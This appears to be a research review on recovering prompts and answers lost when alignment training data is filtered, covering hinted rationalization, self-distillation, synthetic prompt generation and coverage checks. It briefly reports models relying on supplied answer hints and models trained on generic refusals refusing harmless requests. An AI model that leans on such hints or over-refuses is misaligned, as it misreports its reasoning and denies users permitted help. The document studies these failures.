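| Blunt refusal | 4% | 36% | 81% |
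| No refusal | 90% | 10% | 10% |

With A, 60% of the accepted answers include an explanation, the same share as without an instruction, but with B only 10% do. A developer who tracked only the acceptance rate would see no difference between A and B.

Lee and colleagues derive a limit on this distortion. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of an answer without the instruction and $\pi(y)$ its probability with the instruction, and let $w(y) = \pi(y)/p(y)$. Let $p^+$ and $\pi^+$ be the same distributions restricted to accepted answers. Then

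$$\text{KL}(\pi^+ \,\|\, p^+) \le \log(1 + V), \qquad V = \frac{\text{Var}(w)}{m^2}$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The mean $m$ and the variance are taken over the answers that the model would write without the instruction and that would pass the check. The instruction multiplies the acceptance rate by $m$, which is 9 for both instructions in the example.

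The proof starts from the ratio $\pi^+(y)/p^+(y)$, which equals $w(y)/m$ among accepted answers. The divergence is therefore the average of $\log(w/m)$ under $\pi^+$. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of $w/m$ under $\pi^+$ equals the average of $(w/m)^2$ under $p^+$, which is $1+V$. The divergence is therefore at most $\log(1+V)$.

An instruction causes no distortion if it makes every acceptable answer more likely by the same factor. Instruction A multiplies both kinds of refusal by 9, so $V$ is 0. Instruction B multiplies explanations by 1.5 and blunt refusals by about 20, so $V$ is 1.04. The limit for B is then 0.71, and the actual divergence is 0.55.

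Lee and colleagues point out that a high acceptance rate does not guarantee a small $V$. Escalate's more forceful instruction might favor blunt refusals even more than the original one does. Because it applies only to prompts that failed earlier, the model could learn to be curt about those subjects. The limit also requires the model to have some chance of giving an acceptable answer without the instruction. Otherwise there is no distribution to compare with, just as weighting fails when no prompts of a kind survive.

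Lee and colleagues checked how natural the recovered answers were by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the text. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's answers and 7.35 on STAR-1, a dataset that relies on a larger model. This suggests that ThinkSafe's answers are closer to what Qwen3-1.7B would write anyway. But repetitive refusals are also easy to predict, so low perplexity can't rule out the kind of distortion that instruction B causes.

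### Answers written with the solution in view

If a problem has a known answer, the developer can give it to the model. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this *rationalization* in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, attempt each problem. If it failed, they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked it to write the reasoning. For a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the hint was "grocery cart". If the reasoning led to the correct answer, they deleted the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had been written without help.

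Without the hints, the method eventually stopped improving because the model learned nothing from problems it could not solve. A model trained with the full method scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, compared with 73.0% for a model about 30 times as large.

A model given the answer as a hint can simply copy it, so comparing its final answer with the reference no longer reveals much. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, where they trained a model to judge whether security alerts were malicious. The model often wrote something like "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious." Training on such text would teach it to rely on a hint that it won't have once deployed. The researchers rewrote the instructions and had a judge model keep only explanations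 that read like independent analysis. Such an explanation can still be an invented justification, so the judge reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Rationalization is also risky when the reference answer is wrong. Ordinary sampling usually drops such a problem, but with a hint, the model can argue persuasively for the wrong answer, and the problem enters the training data. Many of the unsolved problems that Chen and colleagues examined were incomplete or may have had bad reference answers, so a developer should check the reference answers before using hints on dropped prompts.

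Flawed reasoning can pass an answer check even without a hint if the answer is easy to guess. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) found that training on every explanation with the right answer did not meaningfully improve logical reasoning. A tool that guided the model's reasoning raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, but some accepted answers were still guesses.

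Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaSTaR* that favoring harder problems increased the rate of flawed reasoning behind correct answers by 9% on average, as evaluated with GPT-4o. They also turned off hints for mathematics because the hints made performance meaningfully worse.

Newer methods avoid having the model imitate text written with the solution in view. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes its own answer without seeing the solution. A second copy of the model, which is given the solution, then calculates the probability of each possible next token at every point in that answer. Training moves the first copy's probabilities toward the second's. This step does not require a correct answer, so a prompt can contribute even if every answer the model writes to it is wrong.

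However, the second copy may favor a step only because it has the solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews evidence that models trained this way can learn shortcuts that don't work without the solution and can lose variety in their reasoning. It cites losses of up to 17% on models that reason at length before answering.

It is also unclear how much the solution contributes. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that models could improve without the correct solution, and that a solution to a different problem sometimes worked better. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) suggests another possible cause of improvement, that the second copy may reason before answering while the first does not. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from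 the recovered solutions. The developer could test this by repeating the training once with no solution and once with a solution to a different problem.

### Answers from a stronger model

A stronger model can often answer prompts that the original model can't, so it is an obvious choice for hard mathematics and code. Wrong answers are also less likely to get through if a program can check them. The evidence for using a stronger model on safety prompts is more mixed.

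Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on SafeChain's answers and compared them with models trained on their own answers. The smallest model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 45.0 to 39.9 with SafeChain, but only to 44.0 with its own answers. Qwen3-8B's score rose by similar amounts with both. However, SafeChain raised the share of unsafe answers that Qwen3-8B gave on StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, from 4.5% to 39.0%. The two datasets differ in more than which model wrote the answers, so this doesn't show that a stronger model's answers are bad training data in general, but developers can't assume that they are safer.

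The mismatch between models can matter more than their relative strength. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when Lee and colleagues trained it on refusals from a DeepSeek model of similar size. Training the DeepSeek model on Qwen's refusals made it safer but also worsened its reasoning.

A stronger model's answer can teach a smaller model the wrong lesson. It may state facts that the smaller model doesn't know, so the smaller model learns to sound confident about things it can't recall reliably. It may skip steps that the smaller model needs. On a contested question, the answer also reflects the judgment of whoever trained the stronger model. If a developer used a model that follows Chinese Communist Party positions to answer its lost questions about Taiwan, the retention rate would rise, but the smaller model would learn those positions.

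### Answers from human experts

Experts are most valuable when the developer doesn't know what a good answer would be. A palliative care doctor could say what someone asking about assisted dying needs to know, and a lawyer could say where it is illegal. Checking model answers against one another can't supply that knowledge.

The main obstacle is cost. According to Khanna and colleagues, a security analyst spends about an hour reviewing one alert. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer et al., 2026) notes that one mathematics dataset needed about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. Even at ten minutes per answer, writing responses to 8,009 lost prompts would take more than 1,300 hours, so the developer would probably pay for only a sample.

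A correct expert answer can still be poor training data. Experts often leave out steps that seem obvious to them. Tong and colleagues considered the human-written solutions in MATH less useful than more detailed synthetic ones. Sick and colleagues point out that imitating curated demonstrations can weaken abilities the model already has, because the demonstrations differ from what the model would write itself.

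On contested prompts, one expert's answer can look like a consensus that doesn't exist. The two experts in MultiPref disagreed on half of their comparisons, so a different expert might have written a very different answer. The developer could have several experts agree on what the answer must include, or record that they disagree, and then let the model write the text. The experts would then spend their time on the judgment the model lacks, and the wording would stay close to the model's own.

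### Recovered answers as imputed data

Statisticians call a filled-in value an *imputation*. Graft resembles hot-deck imputation, which replaces a missing income, for example, with that of a similar respondent. Having a model write the answer is closer to regression imputation, which predicts the missing value from the recorded ones. Both methods produce a dataset that looks complete but contains some assumed values.

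Graft is appropriate only if every lost prompt should be refused and a generic refusal is adequate. López-Ávila and colleagues use it only for refusals, because a helpful answer depends on what the user asked. Even a refusal may need to depend on the request. Someone who asks how to end their life needs a different response from someone who wants propaganda, and a neutral refusal could harm the first person. Generic refusals may also teach a model to refuse too much, though the evidence is indirect. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B refused 37.6% of the safe XSTest prompts after training with DirectRefusal, which attaches the same fixed reasoning to every refusal. DirectRefusal differs from ThinkSafe in other ways too, so the fixed reasoning may not be the only cause.

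Using model-written answers often means assuming that the lost prompts resemble the surviving ones. Suppose again that the pipeline kept 1,000 contested prompts, of which annotators think the model should answer 700 and refuse 300. The developer uses these to train a model that responds to the 1,000 lost prompts, and it also answers 700 and refuses 300. If the lost prompts were missing at random (MAR), these proportions would be about right. If annotators would have wanted the model to answer only 300 of the lost prompts, at least 400 of the new answers are wrong. In both cases the retention rate would be 100% and the R-indicator would be 1, so neither measure would reveal the mistake.

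Filling in one answer per prompt also hides how uncertain that answer is. Rubin later developed multiple imputation, in which the analyst fills in each missing value several times and measures how much the results vary. A developer could similarly prepare several versions of the recovered data, each with different assumptions about which contested prompts to refuse, and train a small model on each. If the models behave very differently on assisted dying, the assumptions matter there and expert labels on that subject are worth paying for.

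The loss record should note where each recovered answer came from, including any hint or instruction, the number of tries and the original prompt of a borrowed refusal. A retention table can then count surviving and recovered answers separately. The developer can also test a recovery method on prompts that already have good answers, hiding those answers and comparing them with the replacements. This test is probably too easy because the lost prompts may be harder, so experts should also review a random sample of the recovered answers. If they reject many of the borrowed refusals but few of the answers from retries, the developer can keep the answers from retries and leave out the prompts with borrowed refusals until someone writes proper answers for them.

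## Judging self-generated prompts as replacements

Sometimes a developer cannot train on the lost prompts. A man with HIV, for example, may have opted out, or his question may contain too much personal detail to keep. The developer can then have a model write new prompts on the same subjects. The developer can easily generate as many prompts as the pipeline lost, but will find it much harder to tell whether the new prompts cover the same kinds of question.

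### Three ways to generate prompts

In the first recipe, the developer shows a model a few human-written seed prompts, asks for more like them, and repeats with different seeds. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the results are often too similar to the seeds and that variety tends to fall as the dataset grows. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a newer version that turns real user queries into templates for new instructions. If the seeds or queries come from prompts that survived filtering, there may be no seed or template for the kinds of prompts that filtering removed.

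Another method combines a topic tree with personas. The developer divides broad subjects into narrower ones and pairs each with a description of who is asking and why. Fifty subjects with 20 subtopics each and 30 personas give 30,000 combinations. López-Ávila and colleagues used subtopics and personas this way for their political requests. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) describes a related method that bases each instruction on a web document, a user and the user's motivation. A topic tree lets the developer require prompts on a given subject, but if the tree has no branch for assisted dying, adding personas will not fill that gap.

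Magpie, the third recipe, gets prompts from a chat model without seeds, topics or a request. A chat model receives text in a fixed template, with markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then wrote a user's message, which they sent back to it to get an answer. They collected 3 million examples from the 8B model and 1 million from the 70B model. The method works even though developers usually mask the prompts during training. Xu and colleagues suspect that models still retain rough information about what the prompts were like.

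More than half of the 70B model's prompts asked for information, and few required reasoning. A model trained on 300,000 of the filtered examples scored 47.9% on grade-school mathematics problems. When Xu and colleagues added 150,000 prompts about mathematics, code and reasoning, the score rose to 63.1%. Developers can therefore use generated prompts to fill a gap they have already found.

Newer methods often target a particular kind of prompt from the start. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on difficult instructions, and *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses a model to generate prompts about safety.

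### Why the same kinds can go missing again

A model trained on filtered data may mostly reproduce what the filter kept. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a Magpie-style method to generate a million samples from OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Many were close copies of training examples, such as a mathematics question with only the answer options changed. Some training examples had much closer matches than others, especially those that resembled text from earlier stages of training or appeared in several versions. Common kinds of prompt are therefore likely to return more often than rare ones. A kind the pipeline removed completely can return only if the model learned about it elsewhere, such as in pretraining.

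Barbero and colleagues also trained a 7B model on about 930,000 of these samples, roughly as many as in the original dataset. Its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 73.8% to 78.5%, but its score on following precise instructions fell from 66.2% to 50.3%. They suspect that the generated data contained too few examples of following precise instructions. The generated examples were also shorter, totaling 850 million tokens compared with 1.3 billion in the original dataset, which may explain part of the drop.

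Safety training can make a generator refuse to write the prompts a developer needs. *ELTEX* (2025) notes that this can happen with requests for synthetic samples about cyberattacks. Magpie makes no request that a model could refuse, but its output still contained very little about some sensitive subjects. A guard model put only 0.002% of the 8B model's examples, or about 60 in 3 million, in its category for suicide and self-harm. The guard model flags harmful content, so this figure probably leaves out prompts from worried parents that received a good answer. The low figure is still a reason to count such prompts before relying on the data.

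New prompts have to pass through the same pipeline as the old ones. Xu and colleagues suggest using a reward model's score to remove poor answers, including refusals. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless question about HIV, that filter would remove the question again. Fang and colleagues removed generated prompts with unusually high perplexity. High perplexity often indicates noise, but broken sentences like those a distressed person might write could also cause it.

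Fang and colleagues measured what happens when developers drop the difficult prompts a second time. They wanted to prevent models from becoming less safe during later training on ordinary tasks, so they made self-generated safety examples 10% of that training data. A guard model flagged some of the answers as unsafe, usually fewer than 10%. The researchers either excluded those prompts or kept them with revised answers. These are the shares of unsafe responses after training:

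| | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either step | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Difficult prompts excluded | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Difficult prompts kept, answers revised | 0.58% | 0.50% |

Excluding the difficult prompts lost most of the possible improvement for Llama 3. This may be partly due to the number of prompts, because the researchers used equal numbers of difficult and easy prompts only when they had enough of both. The measure doesn't count refusals of harmless requests. One of the supposed failures was an answer that agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, which many people would consider harmless. Revising such answers into refusals could teach the model to refuse too much.

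### Rare cases under repeated training

These losses can build up if each new model learns from prompts that the previous one wrote. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that language models may collapse when developers repeatedly fine-tune them on generated text. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) summarize this result in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, along with a statistical analysis in which Mohamed Seddik and colleagues found that the tails of the original distribution disappear. In a prompt pool, the tails are the rare kinds of question.

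Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a kind makes up 0.1% of the data, and each model learns from 2,000 prompts that the previous model wrote. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the mix it was trained on, the chance that the first round contains no prompts of that kind is

$$0.999^{2000} \approx 14\%$$

Once this kind of prompt disappears, later models have no examples of it to copy. The chance that it has disappeared is about 54% after five rounds and 71% after ten.

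A generator that under-produces the kind speeds this up. If each model writes it only 80% as often as it appeared in the training data, its expected share falls to 11% of the original after ten rounds. Mixing in real data limits the decline. If a fraction $m$ of each round's data consists of real prompts with the original mix, the share eventually settles at

$$\frac{m}{1 - 0.8\,(1-m)}$$

of its original level, which is 36% when $m$ is 0.1 and 83% when it is 0.5. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that errors stayed limited when they added each round's generated data to the original real data instead of replacing it.

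Real data can preserve only the kinds that survived the pipeline, however.

A single round of generated data may do less damage. Zhang and Pavlick tested a known weakness in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models often answer yes if all the words in the second sentence appear in the first, even though "the nurse thanked the judge" does not follow from "the judge thanked the nurse". They expected training on synthetic examples to worsen this weakness while improving general accuracy. Only one of six versions of Llama 2 7B trained on different amounts of real data clearly showed both effects.

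Real examples usually reduced the weakness more than synthetic ones did, or worsened it less. When the researchers selected synthetic examples that fit the faulty rule, accuracy on the hardest cases fell toward zero. The experiment covers one task and an old model, but it suggests that ordinary generated data does not necessarily make a blind spot worse.

### Measured gaps between synthetic and real questions

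The clearest comparisons come from systems that search documents to answer questions. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) studied a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw. They generated questions from its documents with Google's Gemini Notebook and also asked students what they had recently needed to know.

| | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,851 | 322 |
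| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| About class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| About the academic calendar | 0% | 7.5% |
| About internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Without a single page that answers them | 0% | 49% |

The chatbot's documents covered every real question about the academic calendar, but the generator wrote no questions in that category. Generating more would probably not have helped much, because a random 165 of the synthetic questions already covered 93% of the categories in the full set, and the rest mainly added more source pages. The synthetic questions also led to a worse choice of search method, because the method that did best on them was the slowest and had no advantage on real questions.

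The 322 real questions came from 89 students, who may have written less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. But *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared synthetic queries with the search logs of the Danish national encyclopedia and found a similar difference in length. Real queries averaged 7 words and synthetic ones 10 to 20. Judging by the synthetic queries, more than 90% of searches needed help from a language model, but only 27.8% of real ones did. Even on synthetic queries rewritten as short keyword phrases, the language model's benefit was 33 percentage points, compared with 14 on real queries.

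Self-generated questions can also cover the same material repeatedly. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) had models write thousands of questions and other requests about three document collections, then traced each one to the passages that supported its answer. Coverage rose quickly, then leveled off at about 93% to 94% of the text in one collection and 76% to 86% in another. A larger generator could raise that level, but coverage still leveled off.

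Varying the instructions had limited benefit because requests for creative tasks, factual questions and summaries often led back to the same passages. Appearance also affected which passages were chosen. When the researchers labeled a dull paragraph the most important passage with a banner above it, the share of questions about that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. Assigning each question a particular sentence reduced this bias. For alignment prompts, the equivalent would be to assign each prompt a kind of question from the drop set.

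### What is known about alignment prompts

Nobody seems to have compared generated alignment prompts with the prompts that a pipeline dropped. Fang and colleagues came closest by comparing generated prompts with the original safety data for OLMo 2. They used MAUVE, which measures how similar the distributions of two sets of texts are, with a maximum score of 1. The model's own prompts scored 0.455, and three public safety datasets averaged 0.293. To interpret 0.455, we would also need the score for two random halves of the original data.

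Fang and colleagues argue that the generated prompts are a reliable substitute because they differ little from the originals. Part of their argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the shares of prompt $x$ in the original and generated distributions. If the generator never writes some kind of prompt in the original data, $Q(x)$ is zero and the divergence is infinite. A moderate similarity score cannot rule this out. The generated data did work well on average, since OLMo 2 gave unsafe responses 0.50% of the time with it and 0.60% with the original data. But a rare subject could do much worse without changing those averages.

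Generated messages also differ from real ones in style. In a test from *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 read a WildChat conversation and reconstructed the user's final message. An AI judge scored how much each message sounded like a user, and the real messages averaged 4.07 while the reconstructions averaged 2.94. The real message won 63% of the comparisons and lost 12%. GPT-5 could see the user's earlier messages, so prompts that a model writes without that context might be even less realistic.

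Real data isn't always more varied, though. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that randomly chosen WildChat users were not necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic datasets, partly because many talked only about coding. Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *CoverSynth*, divided five document collections into groups of related concepts and found that existing test sets left 31% to 59% of the groups without a question. Their generator, which targeted neglected groups, left fewer empty in every collection and none in three. The researchers work at Scale AI and were testing their own method, but this is good evidence that a generator with a list of targets can cover more than an existing set of questions, although its coverage is then limited mainly by that list.

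### An acceptance procedure

A developer can check a set of replacements in five steps:

1. Sort the lost prompts into kinds and decide how many replacements each kind needs.
2. Count how many of those kinds the replacements cover.
3. Have people judge whether the replacements sound real.
4. Send the replacements through the whole pipeline and record which ones drop out.
5. Train a model on the survivors of that step and test it on real lost prompts.

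The developer should first compare the replacements with the drop set, because a comparison with the surviving prompts would give the best score to a generator that copies them. For users who opted out, the developer has to rely on interviews or ask specialists such as nurses.

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate part of this comparison. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. They list the relevant features that appear in a reference dataset but not in the training data, then generate examples of each. A model trained on 2,000 examples reached a win rate comparable to one trained on 300,000 from Magpie. A developer could use the drop set as the reference, but should require several examples of each feature, because this method counts a feature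 as covered after a single example.

Suppose the developer generates 300 prompts to replace the 300 lost prompts about assisted dying. People sort both sets by what the user wants.

| What the user wants | Lost prompts | Replacements | Left after the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know what the law allows | 60 | 190 | 185 |
| Arguments for and against | 30 | 90 | 85 |
| To support a dying relative | 80 | 20 | 10 |
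| To understand their own options as a patient | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on caring for a patient who asks to die | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 280 |

The row counts match, and the pipeline keeps 93% of the replacements. But two of the five kinds, which made up 130 of the 300 lost prompts, have no replacements at all. To measure the overlap, the developer can take the smaller of the two numbers in each row and add them up:

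$$\frac{60 + 30 + 20 + 0 + 0}{300} = 37\%$$

After the replacements go through the pipeline, their overlap with the lost prompts falls to 33%. This second round of losses is small, but it removes half of the replacement prompts from relatives. The developer should therefore log these losses by kind and find out which filter caused them before generating more prompts. It could then ask for 90 prompts from patients, 40 from people who care for them and 70 more from relatives, and drop most of the extra questions about the law.

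The same counting is useful for real logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large bursts of prompts with identical templates in a recent version of WildChat, so thousands of its rows may represent a single kind of request.

For the third step, the developer can show judges pairs of prompts of the same kind, one real and one generated, without saying which is which. If the judges pick out the generated one about half the time, they can't tell the difference. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The judges should include people who know these conversations well, such as palliative care nurses for prompts about assisted dying. Length alone could reveal which prompts are generated. In Kucia and Gawlik's data, a random synthetic question would be longer than a random real one at least 92% of the time.

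Unrealistic style can also affect what the model learns. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that varied style mattered more than varied topics when training models to recognize what a user wants. If every generated question about suicide is calm and grammatical, a model may handle calm questions well and miss a frantic one. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes training models on WildChat to write the user's side of the conversation, instead of having assistants play users. Such a model can pick up the habits of its training data. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), a classifier trained only on real conversations correctly identified, 59% to 75% of the time, which of two datasets a user model had learned from, where chance is 50%.

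Judging whether prompts sound real cannot replace counting the kinds of prompts. All 190 questions about the law could sound real, and the patients would still be missing. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) makes a similar point about generated data in general, and recommends using real examples to learn what should vary before generating anything.

The last step shows whether the replacements work. In the earlier matched experiment, the model succeeded on 62% of questions about assisted dying after training with the real examples and on 41% without them. Suppose a third copy trains on the same number of generated examples instead and succeeds on 50% of the same real test prompts. The replacements would have recovered

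$$\frac{50 - 41}{62 - 41} = 43\%$$

of what the real prompts contributed. If the developer may not train on any real prompts of this kind, it can still compare the copy trained on replacements with one trained on extra ordinary prompts. It would also need real test questions, perhaps from patients and relatives who agree to provide them. Generated test questions could hide a gap in the same way as a filtered test set.

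The developer should also report the results for each kind of prompt. An average of 50% could mean that the model improved a little on everything, or that it improved a lot on legal questions and not at all on questions from patients. In the second case, the developer could accept the self-generated legal questions and have clinicians write the patient questions.
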